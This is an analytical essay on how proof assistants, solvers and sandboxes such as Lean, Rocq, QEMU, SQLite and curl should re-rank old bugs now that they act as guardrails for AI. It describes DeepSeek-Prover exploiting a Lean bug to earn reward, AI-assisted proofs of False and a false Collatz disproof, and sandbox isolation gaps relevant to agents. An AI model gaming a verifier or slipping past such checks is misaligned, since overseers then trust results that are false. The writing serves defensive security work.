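# Reassessing low-priority vulnerabilities when a tool becomes AI safety infrastructure

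## How a bug gets its priority, and what changes when the user is an AI

Maintainers cannot fix every bug at once, so they rank them, partly by who they think uses the program and for what. Proof assistants check mathematical proofs, solvers answer questions in formal logic, and sandboxes confine a running program to a limited area of a computer. People built these tools largely for experts, who wanted a right answer and sometimes made mistakes. AI companies and their customers now also use them as guardrails, to decide whether to accept an AI system's output or action, or to limit what the system can reach. A bug that hardly mattered to the experts may matter a good deal in a guardrail, even if the code has not changed.

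A bug in the proof assistant Lean, which came to light in spring 2025, is a small example. Lean's `apply?` command searches the library for results that might help with the current step. A user types it, reads the suggestions, picks one and deletes the command. *LeanTree* (2025), a paper on automated proof search, explains that the command must not stay in a finished proof because Lean treats it as a placeholder for a missing step. Lean normally warns about such placeholders, but in version 4.9.0, a particular combination of the command with another feature suppressed the warning, and Lean never passed the proof to its checker. An expert has no reason to leave the command in a finished proof, let alone in that combination. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) could not say whether anyone had noticed the bug before.

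A model trained by the Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the bug. In each round of training, according to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the model got 256 problems and wrote 32 candidate proofs for each. A candidate earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not, so any other input that made Lean report success earned the same reward as a proof. The smaller version of the model solved 13 university competition problems that the larger one had missed, and the DeepSeek team described its distinctive way of handling cardinal numbers as skill discovery. Rute pointed out that the same technique could trigger the bug, and counted at least three accepted proofs that depended on it. The damage was slight. Rute expected a loss of less than one percentage point on the benchmark miniF2F, newer versions of Lean already had a fix, and according to *Prover Agent* (2025),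 the second version of DeepSeek's paper corrected the results.

If one proof attempt in a million hits a given flaw by chance, a mathematician who makes ten attempts a day would wait about 270 years for it. One round of DeepSeek's training includes 8,192 attempts, so a hundred rounds have a 56 per cent chance of at least one hit. Once a hit earns a reward, training makes further hits more likely, and the odds rise above one in a million.

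A user triggers a flaw accidentally while trying to do what the tool checks for. Deliberate triggering here means that someone or something searches for whatever gets past the check, even without intending to deceive. One reply to Rute's post observed that, from the model's side, these simply were correct proofs. Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, makes a similar distinction in *Validating a Lean Proof*. There, an "honest" proof attempt may contain mistakes but aims at a valid proof, while a "malicious" one exploits bugs or misleads the user. The manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious class. That is a sensible rule for choosing how thoroughly to check a proof, whatever one thinks about the motives of language models.

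Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, go further and conclude from the DeepSeek case that provers trained in this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three bad proofs are too little evidence for a claim about "any" loophole. This kind of search may well miss a flaw that takes several unlikely steps, none of which increases reward on its own. But a maintainer who reads "nobody would hit this by accident" in an old bug report can no longer treat that as enough reason to give the bug low priority.

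### What the tools do, and what it means for them to fail

The mathematician Thomas Hales describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The software for writing and checking such proofs is large, but Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that a user has to trust only the kernel, the small program that checks each proof step. The rest of the software can be wrong, as long as the kernel checks the result and rejects bad proofs. The DeepSeek bug was outside the kernel and did harm by preventing the proof from reaching it.

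The main danger with a proof assistant is that it accepts a false theorem. Logicians call a flaw that allows this a soundness bug. Such a bug tends to make every statement provable, because in Lean's logic a single contradiction proves everything else. An independent checker, a separately written program that rechecks the proof, guards against soundness bugs in any one kernel. Checkers can't catch a badly written theorem, because they verify only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 398 provable defects, such as false or vacuous statements, in five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The people who wrote the problems made these errors, so fixing Lean would not remove them.

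A solver takes a list of logical constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them. To find out whether a program can ever divide by zero, an engineer encodes the program and the condition "the divisor is zero" as constraints. If the solver finds values, they show how the bug can occur. If it reports that none exist, the engineer concludes that the program never divides by zero. The dangerous error is therefore a wrong report that none exist, because it makes an unsafe program look safe and gives the engineer no example to inspect.

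A sandbox limits what a program can access without evaluating whether each action is harmful. It might start the program with access to one folder and no network, and rely on the operating system to block everything else. It fails when the program reads, writes or contacts anything outside those limits.

All these tools can also err in the other direction, by rejecting a good proof, giving up on a solvable question or blocking a harmless file access. These errors are a nuisance and can tempt people to switch the tool off, but they don't let anything bad through. Much of what follows depends on which kind of error a bug causes.

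### From discovery to public record

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could use to break a security promise the project makes about its software. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and whether a bug is one depends on the promise. Projects that state their promises do so in a threat model, which describes who might attack the software, what capabilities those attackers would have, and which attacks the project commits to stopping.

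Severity and priority are often confused. Severity is how bad the consequences are if someone exploits the flaw, and many organisations score it from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Priority is how soon the maintainers will work on the flaw, given their other work. A severe flaw may get a low priority if it is in a feature nobody uses, and a trivial one on a login page may get fixed the same afternoon.

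A bug report usually starts with a finder, who may be a user, a hired researcher or, by now, an AI agent. The finder either writes to the maintainers privately or opens an entry in the public bug tracker. Somebody on the project then triages the report, deciding whether it describes a security bug, how urgent it is and who handles it. The maintainers reproduce the flaw, write a fix, test it and release a new version. A fix can come quickly. The Lean developers pushed one for a July 2026 kernel bug one hour after the public report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

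If triage finds a vulnerability, the finder or the maintainers request a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) while the repair is under way. A CVE is a public identifier and record for a single vulnerability, and only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign one. The software's maintainer may be a CNA, but many small projects are not and turn to another organisation. The CNA first reserves a number so that people can refer to the flaw while the details stay private. Once the fix is out, or an agreed delay has passed, the CNA publishes the record with a description, the affected versions and a reference. Vulnerability databases then copy the record and may add a severity score. If the report turns out to be mistaken, the CNA marks the record as rejected.

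Adopters, the organisations that use someone else's tool, mostly learn about vulnerabilities at the end of this process, through scanners that compare their installed software with published records. If a vulnerability is triaged as an ordinary bug, nobody requests a CVE, so the scanner has no record to match. The fix may still arrive in the next release, with a line in the notes, but an adopter who relies on the scanner won't learn that the old version is vulnerable.

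### Three grounds for a low priority

A maintainer may put off fixing a bug because they judge that it would do little harm, that it is unlikely to occur, or that triggering it requires capabilities the threat model assumes attackers lack. All three reasons can lead to the same "low" rating in the tracker, but a new use for the tool affects each one differently.

The claim about likelihood is the most fragile because it depends on the inputs that users tend to supply, and a system rewarded for passing the check supplies different ones. The claim can therefore become false even if the flaw stays the same. AI has also made flaws easier to find on purpose. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that "AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in our software", including Lean's kernel.

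The harm a bug does depends on what the user does with the tool's answer. A wrong verdict that wasted a graduate student's afternoon does more harm when a program acts on it without a human in between. But some minor bugs can stay minor when the user is an AI. A bug that makes a proof assistant reject some valid proofs is still a nuisance when an AI wrote them, so a maintainer who had filed it as minor would have no strong reason to reopen it.

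Lean's release notes, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), describe a kernel bug that an attacker could use only by running code in the same process as the kernel. According to the notes, the bug opened no new line of attack, because such an attacker already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but anyone who lets an AI write Lean files and builds them without isolation cannot assume that an attacker lacks this access, since Lean files can contain code that runs during the build. Fixing this one bug would help these users little because the blunter ways remain open. They need a different set-up. For dishonest proofs, Lean recommends a tool named comparator, which builds the untrusted file in a sandbox and rechecks the exported proof outside it. This bug did not affect comparator.

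Six days later, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug that worked even against comparator. An adopter who had blocked the blunter methods still had to worry about this one. Whether the argument from powers holds therefore depends on how each adopter runs the tool, which the maintainer may not know.

Re-rating means giving a known bug a new priority because the tool's use has changed, even though its code has not. On this account, the first bugs to review are those that let something bad through but were ranked low because they seemed unlikely to be triggered. Next are those ranked low because of the powers involved, and the priority of most of these depends on how the adopter configures the tool.

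### Where the tools already serve as guardrails

Proof checking has changed fastest. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, had written 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*). Nobody is going to read all of that, so the case for accepting the proof is that Lean checked it, that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the library's own statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, writing in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), says he put the files in a sandbox before trying to compile them, since AI-generated code could in theory delete everything on the machine. Benjamin Friedman, another mathematician, believes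 claims verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), in which case the authority is a program that has bug reports of its own.

Checks based on formal logic now also run on ordinary chatbot answers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that translates a company's rules into formal logic and tests an AI's answers against them. It became generally available in August 2025 (AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025)) and reached Sydney in June 2026. Its intended customers include finance, healthcare and legal services (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026)). AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* does not name a solver, but the limits it lists, such as timeouts on non-linear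 arithmetic, are typical of one. The service only reports its findings, and the customer's application determines whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. A solver bug is probably not the most likely cause of a wrong verdict here either, because language models first translate the text into logic and can get the translation wrong.

Sandboxes restrict coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on a developer's machine. Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask permission for each command. *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Anthropic replaced those requests with preset limits on file and network access, within which the agent works freely. According to Anthropic's setup instructions, a general-purpose isolation tool called bubblewrap enforces the file limits on Linux. This setup is more convenient because it removes a human check, so the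 sandbox has to stop some of the actions that a person would have refused.

### Embarrassment and danger

When DeepSeek's model got past Lean, a benchmark score was slightly too high and some researchers had to correct a paper. If the Fermat proof turned out to rest on a kernel bug, Anthropic would be embarrassed, but the theorem would still be true, because mathematicians have had Andrew Wiles's proof since 1995. In much AI-written mathematics, an error may waste the time of people who build on it, but nobody gets hurt.

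Other users of the same kernel stand to lose more. Lean's developers report that engineers are verifying Microsoft's core cryptographic library in Lean, and that AWS has put into service a verified component for protecting personal data. They are also working with Signal to verify its messaging protocol. A false theorem in one of these projects could expose messages or records that had been certified as secure. With coding agents, a false theorem could lead to harm even more directly, because once a program has left its sandbox, there may be no later reader to catch the mistake.

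High stakes alone do not overturn a bug's old ranking. When engineers write the proofs and want them to be right, maintainers can still rank a bug by how likely someone is to trigger it by accident. That ranking becomes unreliable when the stakes are high and the proof writer is rewarded for passing. Both conditions are starting to occur together. The Signal project plans to use AI, and a general-purpose AI has already converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct. A maintainer reading a bug report cannot tell from the kernel code whether the next proof it checks will concern prime numbers or the encryption of somebody's messages.

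## How open-source projects decide what counts as a security bug

Maintainers cannot secure their software for every use, so they decide in advance which uses they will protect. Triage starts by checking whether a report concerns one of those uses. For example, a bug that lets a crafted file overwrite a program's memory counts as a security bug if the maintainers expect users to open strangers' files, but as an ordinary bug if they expect users to open only files they made or trust. Reports about unprotected uses usually get no CVE and no private handling, however bad the crash.

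Whoever triages a report can compare it with the project's written threat model to decide whether it describes a security bug, so maintainers don't have to argue about the question each time.

### The same flaw in two modes of QEMU

QEMU imitates a whole computer so that one operating system, the guest, can run inside another, the host. Where the processor has virtualization features, QEMU can use them through an accelerator such as Linux's KVM, which runs the guest's code directly on the processor at close to full speed. Otherwise, QEMU's Tiny Code Generator (TCG) translates the guest's instructions into ones the host can execute. TCG is slower, but it needs no special hardware and can imitate a different kind of processor.

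QEMU's *Security* limits security bugs to the virtualization use case, in which the developers treat the guest and any disk images that users supply as untrusted. A malicious guest must not gain control of QEMU or reach another guest's data. Bugs in the non-virtualization use case "are not considered security bugs at this time", and the developers warn users not to rely on it for isolation.

A flaw in an emulated network card might let a guest take over the QEMU process on the host. If it affected a cloud company running customers' systems under KVM on a standard PC model, the maintainers would follow QEMU's *Security Process* by confirming the flaw, preparing a fix in private and getting a CVE through Red Hat, because QEMU cannot assign CVEs itself. If the flaw appeared only under TCG, they would generally remove the report's confidential marker at once and treat it as an ordinary bug, even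 though the guest would gain the same control over the host. TCG users do benefit from fixes to code that both modes share, but nobody has promised them anything about flaws that affect only TCG.

A user running KVM is inside the security boundary only if the machine type, meaning the model of computer that QEMU imitates, is also on a list. Maydell (2025), in *docs/system/security*, introduced the list because some users wanted KVM's speed on an imitated development board, the imx8, whose code the developers did not want to defend against hostile guests. Under the earlier policy, the developers could not offer KVM on the board without also defending its code. Now they can offer it to users who trust the guest, while anyone running an untrusted guest has to pick a different machine type.

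Maydell also explains why the two modes differ. Much of QEMU's code is old, its authors did not have malicious guests in mind, and the project lacks the people to "audit, fix and defend it". These reasons do not imply that a flaw in the undefended code would do less damage. The developers accept that in principle TCG should meet the same security requirements as the other mode.

Some flaws don't count as security bugs even under KVM. In July 2026, Berrangé's *[PATCH] docs* began to document exclusions that the maintainers had until then applied from experience. For instance, if only the guest's administrator can crash QEMU, the maintainers regard the crash as self-inflicted, because the guest has brought down its own machine. That reasoning mostly holds when the guest is an AI agent, since an agent that crashes its own virtual machine has stopped itself, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous.

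Another exclusion is more of a problem for people who run agents. When a virtual machine runs inside another and has direct access to a hardware device, it may be able to trigger flaws in the outermost QEMU, two levels up. The maintainers want to fix such bugs but do not currently triage them as security flaws. A company that rents a cloud machine and starts a virtual machine inside it for each agent already nests virtual machines in this way. Whether the exclusion affects the company depends on how it assigns devices, which its AI team may never have had a reason to check.

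### What SQLite, Binutils and curl leave out

SQLite is a small database engine that programmers build into their applications. According to SQLite's page on CVEs, which its developers updated in August 2026, every past vulnerability required an attacker either to run SQL commands of their own choosing or to get the application to open a malicious database file. Few applications allow either. Anyone who can run arbitrary SQL can already tie up the computer with a valid query that never finishes, so a bug that crashes the database gives them little new ability to do harm. The developers know of only two applications, the browsers Chrome and Safari, that deliberately let anonymous outsiders run SQL. They tell most other users that an older version "should work just fine".

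This advice applies only if the application writes its own SQL. The advice for developers who must run SQL from untrusted sources is to keep up with the latest patches and take extra precautions. This stricter advice probably also applies when a language model writes an application's queries, because a hostile email or web page that the model has read can influence them. But a programmer who adds such a feature to an existing product may still be following the less strict advice.

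GNU Binutils is a set of tools for building and inspecting program files. Under its *Binutils Security Process*, a bug counts as a security bug only if it lets someone do things that the user running the tool has no permission to do, or if it makes the tool add a vulnerability to the program it builds. The maintainers assume that input files are trustworthy. If a bug needs a crafted file, the reporter must show that it crosses a boundary, for example by running code as another user or escaping from a sandbox. The maintainers exclude the inspection tools from the policy because those tools do not produce executable files.

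Clifton (2026), in *RFC*, proposed the rule about input in May because almost all Binutils CVEs of the previous few years had come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds a tool huge numbers of malformed files until one causes a crash. The first reply, which included the words "Please go ahead," came 49 minutes later.

One difficulty is that people use inspection tools to look at files they don't trust. In a mailing-list discussion of the policy, one participant worried that just examining a file with `objdump` could send a confidential document to a stranger. Poyarekar replied that opening an untrusted file is no different in principle from running an untrusted script, and that the sandbox should keep the user safe.

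That division of labour works as long as someone takes responsibility for isolation. A company might have an AI agent examine suspicious programs with `objdump`. The Binutils maintainers leave isolation to a sandbox and advise using one, so the company runs the agent in QEMU. Because the programs are built for a different kind of processor, QEMU runs in TCG mode, which its maintainers tell users not to rely on for isolation. Both policies are reasonable, but no one has promised the company that the agent will be isolated.

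The fourth project, curl, transfers data over the internet, either as a command or as a library inside other programs. Its policy lists many things that are not security issues, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. The usual argument is that an application must already cope with the same problems from harmless causes. The team also closes reports of minor flaws that affect only releases more than three years old.

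According to another item on the list, "all bets are off" if an attacker can trick somebody into running a curl command of the attacker's design. The attacker could just as well have the victim run a command that wipes the disk. This reasoning is convincing when a person is typing the commands, but the operator of an AI agent may have allowed it to run curl and blocked commands that delete files. An attacker who can influence the agent then can't make it run a more harmful command, so it matters which curl options the agent uses. This would still not be a flaw in curl, which does what its command line specifies, but the operator can't rely on the curl team's reasoning to conclude that the risk is small.

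The curl team gives each report that passes the first test one of four severity levels, from LOW to CRITICAL, which it prefers to CVSS scores. Project lead Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, explains that the team does not know how people use curl, so it rates each flaw "from a pure curl point of view", and those affected may rate it differently. A LOW flaw is truly hard or unlikely to trigger. The team treats anything less serious as an ordinary bug and intends to classify more reports that way. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models find problems in "crazy sequences or option combinations" that no real application would use.

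curl can fairly decline a report of a bug that depends on certain options, because the application's programmer, not an attacker at the other end of the connection, normally chooses them. This reason is much weaker for a proof assistant that checks an AI's work, because the AI is the untrusted party and writes the whole input, as DeepSeek's model did.

### The workload behind the exclusions

The curl project has published unusually detailed figures on the burden that vulnerability reports place on its maintainers. It started paying for reports in April 2019 and stopped on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the decision to stop as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The team moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this move was a mistake and that reports returned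 to HackerOne on March 1, still without payment.

Worthless AI-generated reports then stopped being a problem, according to Stenberg. The share of reports the team confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to 15 or 16 per cent, at or above its level before AI. Many of the rest described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. It is hard to tell how much of this came from ending the payments, because the models people use to find bugs were also improving.

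Better reports did not reduce the team's workload. By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to figures from Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. With 15 per cent of reports confirmed, that rate means about one new vulnerability a week, plus about six other reports that somebody has to investigate and answer. In early June the team had thirteen CVEs waiting for its next release, already more than for any previous release (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*). The October release fixed twenty-two vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough for the team to bring the date forward, as Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

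On October 26, the project began asking reporters to file LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders could share the work. Stenberg says the team could quickly rate over 90 per cent of submissions from recent years below HIGH. He describes the main maintainers as overloaded and the change as part of a "survival strategy".

The team also considered dismissing LOW issues altogether but decided that it couldn't, because the CVE programme has an appeals process and somebody else will assign a CVE to a real vulnerability if the project refuses. This already happens to SQLite, whose developers neither write nor track CVEs. Outsiders often publish a record weeks after the developers have fixed the bug, without telling them. Six of the 2026 records on SQLite's page describe flaws that nobody could reproduce, and the developers think that an AI hallucinated them. A project's threat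 model therefore determines how its own maintainers handle a report, but not what an adopter's scanner will find in the public databases.

FFmpeg, a volunteer project whose software decodes video and audio, quarreled publicly with Google in 2025. Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, had reported a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a format from the games company LucasArts. The code mattered for the first 10 to 20 frames of a single game from 1995, according to the It's FOSS article *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. The maintainers questioned whether a company of Google's size should search volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes. They still patched this one quickly, according to TechSpot, and insisted that they take security seriously.

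FFmpeg's maintainers have a strong case about who should do the work. The age of the game is a weaker argument, because it means only that few people will encounter the flaw by accident. FFmpeg selects a decoder to suit the file it receives, so an attacker can reach the old decoder by sending a file in the old format to any application that includes that decoder and accepts video from strangers.

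AI agents can now produce bug reports faster than the maintainers of any of these projects can read them. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents translate parts of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. Other agents checked the translations and had accepted 4,071 functions by November 9. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 (13 per cent) let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

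How many of the 55 are security bugs also depends on the threat model. Someone who can run Python on a machine can usually already do whatever the user's account allows. For most people, a crash of this kind, like a crash from hostile SQL, is therefore unpleasant but gives an attacker no new power. The same crash could be a security bug for a service that runs an AI's Python code and relies on restrictions inside the interpreter to contain it, because corrupted memory might let the code get around those restrictions.

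QEMU's maintainers have responded to such volumes with quotas. QEMU's *Reporting a bug* allows one person to file at most five tool-assisted reports a week and have no more than ten open at a time. At five a week, filing 418 reports would take 84 weeks. If reporters ignore the limits, the maintainers may close their reports in bulk, "even if valid". This protects the maintainers' time, but a closed report doesn't always mean the bug is harmless.

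### When an adopter relies on an excluded use

The main argument for a narrow scope is that it saves maintainers time. When they promise to defend a use, they must quickly investigate, fix and announce any flaws that affect it. Volunteers who spend a week on fuzzed files that no one would open can't spend that week on other work. Promising more than they can deliver would also mislead adopters more than openly excluding some uses. Maintainers can still fix bugs that fall outside the scope. SQLite's developers usually fix bugs within hours of a report, whatever they think of the CVE, and the curl team's policy is to fix every bug it knows about.

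An exclusion protects only the people who learn of it and act on it, and there is some evidence that many don't. QEMU's maintainers do not usually count excessive memory use as a security flaw, because they expect whoever runs the host to plan for it. In a reply to Berrangé, the developer Michael Tsirkin objected that existing management software does not seem to do much of this planning. This is one developer's impression, but it concerns software written specifically to run virtual machines, whose developers are likelier than most to have read the documentation. Even people who look for flaws often skip the documentation. Stenberg says they commonly report behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

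An adopter can also end up using an excluded mode without intending to. Many rented cloud machines do not give customers access to the processor's virtualization features. A team that moves its agents to such a machine can keep QEMU running by switching to TCG. The virtual machine starts as before but runs more slowly. When someone reports a flaw that affects only TCG, the maintainers will generally make the report public immediately and not request a CVE. The team's scanner will then not flag the flaw, but anyone who reads the bug tracker can study it before a fix exists.

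QEMU's developers mark which machine types, accelerators and devices they intend as a security boundary, and a start-up setting called `insecure-input` controls what happens when a user picks one without the mark. With `reject`, QEMU refuses to run it. With `warn`, QEMU prints a message and continues. The default, `accept`, permits everything without a message, as QEMU always has. Changing the default to `reject` would break things for the many people who run guests they trust. Changing it to `warn` would only add a line of output for them, and it would alert the team in the example that the maintainers don't treat its configuration as a security boundary. Until the default changes, adopters who use QEMU to contain an AI can set `reject` themselves.

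The maintainers could also start treating bugs in an excluded mode as security bugs. QEMU excludes TCG because of a shortage of people, so a company that wants to confine agents with TCG could pay for the audit and the years of maintenance that a security promise would require. That would be expensive, and most companies could probably rent machines that support KVM for less.

Most exclusions are harder to build into the software than QEMU's. SQLite cannot detect whether a programmer or a language model wrote a query, and `objdump` cannot detect who sent a file. Only the adopter knows that, so a programmer who connects a model to an old SQLite database has to reread the developers' advice and recognize that the part about untrusted SQL now applies.

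## Proof assistants: from accidental errors to deliberately false proofs

The developers of Rocq, a proof assistant known until 2025 as Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs in its stable releases. As of version 8.20, Coq's *critical-bugs.md* described 55 bugs, six of them unfixed. Most entries have a line on risk, and in more than a dozen of these the developers estimate whether a user might hit the bug by chance or by mistake. They call one flaw "unprobable by chance" and another "unrealistic to be exploited by chance". They rated one bug "critical" because it gave wrong answers to anyone who did arithmetic on large numbers on a 32-bit computer.

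These ratings help users who want to know whether their own proofs are at risk. They are a poor guide to the risk from an AI rewarded for getting proofs past Rocq, because the AI needs only one flaw and can search for it. A flaw that honest users never hit may also last longer, since nobody reports it. In May 2006, Rocq's developers introduced an error in the rules that keep types from becoming circular. They fixed one form of it in October 2011, noting that it was unlikely to come up by chance, and a more general form only in August 2019.

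Other ratings depend on what an attacker would need. One of the unfixed flaws affects only `coqchk`, a separate program that rechecks the files Rocq has compiled. The developers rated its risk "none" because exploiting it would require a specially made compiled file, and they had not fully worked out how to do it. The flaw poses no risk to someone who compiled the file from their own proof. But a separate checker is most useful for files from somebody else, and an AI could supply a specially made one. Adopters can avoid the problem by accepting only source files from the AI and compiling them themselves.

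Another unfixed entry concerns the command that lists a proof's assumptions, which can omit certain unsafe settings. The developers rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run `coqchk` and as none for people who do, since `coqchk` rejects the file. The project had long listed the problem in its own documentation when VulnCheck, a security company, published it as a vulnerability in 2026. *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, the company's advisory, repeats the developers' rating.

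Isabelle, another proof assistant, has a similar history. Its creator, Lawrence Paulson, told Schmalz (2012) on the Isabelle mailing list that he had never seen a piece of work "spoilt by soundness bugs", though he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models or incorrect axioms. In the mailing-list thread *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (FOM, 2018), he recalled that a "sufficiently devious" user could once get Isabelle to accept a circular definition and then prove that 1 = 0. He did not consider this a soundness bug, because he thought users should take responsibility for their definitions. In January 2026 he counted about one soundness error a decade in Isabelle, and described a flaw from 2025 as one that users were "unlikely to bump into by accident".

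Paulson's count is reassuring about past work in Isabelle, but it is weaker evidence about how many errors remain, because it covers errors found while most users were trying to prove true theorems. Tjark Weber wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Makarius, one of Isabelle's main developers, that proof assistants evolved in a setting where "users typically act in good faith". He added that few people outside a small community understand that an Isabelle file from a stranger is not in itself a machine-checked proof.

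Lean's developers were also relaxed about security. In the April thread *Vulnerabilities*, Böving (2023) asked his colleagues to respond to a report from an automatic vulnerability finder. Sebastian Ullrich replied that it could "hardly be worse" than Lean's intentional policy of letting a Lean file run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. He also noticed that the same tool had filed identical reports with 800 other projects, so he had good reason not to take it seriously. Kevin Buzzard said he marked his students' Lean projects inside a virtual machine in case one of them deleted his hard drive, and Johan Commelin suggested that a student could edit the spreadsheet of marks instead.

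Commelin had described a real problem with using Lean to grade work. If a submission can alter its own grade, the student no longer has to prove anything. Everyone in the thread was joking about it, and Lean's developers could do so because they knew the students.

### Searching for flaws on purpose

In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. The statement False should have no proof, so each one exploited a soundness bug. The model also produced three such proofs for other Lean checkers, but none for Lean's official kernel.

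These numbers don't prove that Lean's kernel is sounder than Rocq's. The experts may have had better tips for one system than for the other, and their help makes it hard to tell what the model could have found alone. By the end of July, people working with AI had found several soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel. Unless the developers introduced all of them after March, Opus 4.6 missed some.

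An ordinary proof file could exploit some of the flaws in Rocq. VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint via Unchecked Cross-Calls* describes an error in the kernel's check that recursive definitions terminate. The error first appeared in version 8.20, and the developers fixed it in version 9.2.0. A false proof that used it needed no plugin or unsafe setting, and Rocq's list of the proof's assumptions would have shown nothing unusual. The flaw now has a CVE, which OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) dates to August 24.

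### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, 2026, the Lean developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, the bug opened no new line of attack.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have been unable to prove or refute this for nearly a century. Kumar's proof had no placeholders for missing steps, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

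A few years ago, an AI's refutation of the Collatz conjecture would have looked absurd. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that language models have recently become good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, "so why not Collatz?" Readers can no longer dismiss such a result just for being surprising, so they must rely more on proof checkers.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it on Lean's public bug tracker. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. In his postmortem of August 1, de Moura explains that the kernel had failed to check one kind of argument in certain type definitions. Lean's front end, which translates what a user types into the kernel's language, does check these arguments. Kumar's proof bypassed the front end with a metaprogram, Lean code that runs during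 the build and can send definitions directly to the kernel.

A mathematician writing ordinary Lean would never have hit the bug, because the front end would have rejected the definition first. If a developer had noticed the missing check in 2023 and ranked it by the chance of an accident, it would have gone to the bottom of the list. That ranking would have been right for the people using Lean at the time.

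De Moura calls it misguided to restrict metaprograms so that nobody could write such a proof, as some people suggested. Lean's front end is untrusted by design, and an attacker who couldn't use a metaprogram could write a compiled file directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions itself. His argument is convincing, and maintainers can also use it to triage similar reports. If the front end happens to block a kernel bug, that explains why no honest user has hit it, but it doesn't protect anyone from a deliberately false proof.

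The kernel bugs are cases where the program failed to follow Lean's rules, and they don't cast doubt on the rules themselves. Werner and Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with the assumption that infinitely many very large sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of them. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore mean a contradiction in a set theory that logicians have studied for decades.

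De Moura said of the Collatz proof, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel. Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, included the fixes. On August 24, de Moura published a second postmortem, about a hunt for kernel soundness bugs, and on October 15 he announced that Lean now came with verified kernels.

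### Which bugs survive export

Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list twelve changes to the kernel and sort the soundness bugs among them into two classes. Some need a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Others survive export, so a separate program that rechecks a false proof still accepts it.

The difference comes from how Lean builds a file. A metaprogram can run in the same process as the kernel, sharing its memory, and may interfere with the checking. Lean's comparator tool avoids this by exporting the finished proof as data and giving it to a fresh copy of the kernel. The metaprogram never runs there, so a bug that needs one in the same process has no effect. The Collatz proof also needed a metaprogram, but only to construct the bad definition. That definition was part of the exported data, so a fresh copy of the kernel made the same mistake.

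| Change in Lean 4.33.0 | Number | Who needed it against false proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug that survives export | 2 | Anyone relying on the official kernel, including comparator users without a second checker |
| Soundness bug that needs hostile code in the kernel's process | 3, and 1 possible case | Anyone who checks a proof in the process that builds it |
| Bug with no known effect on soundness | 2 | Nobody, as far as is known |
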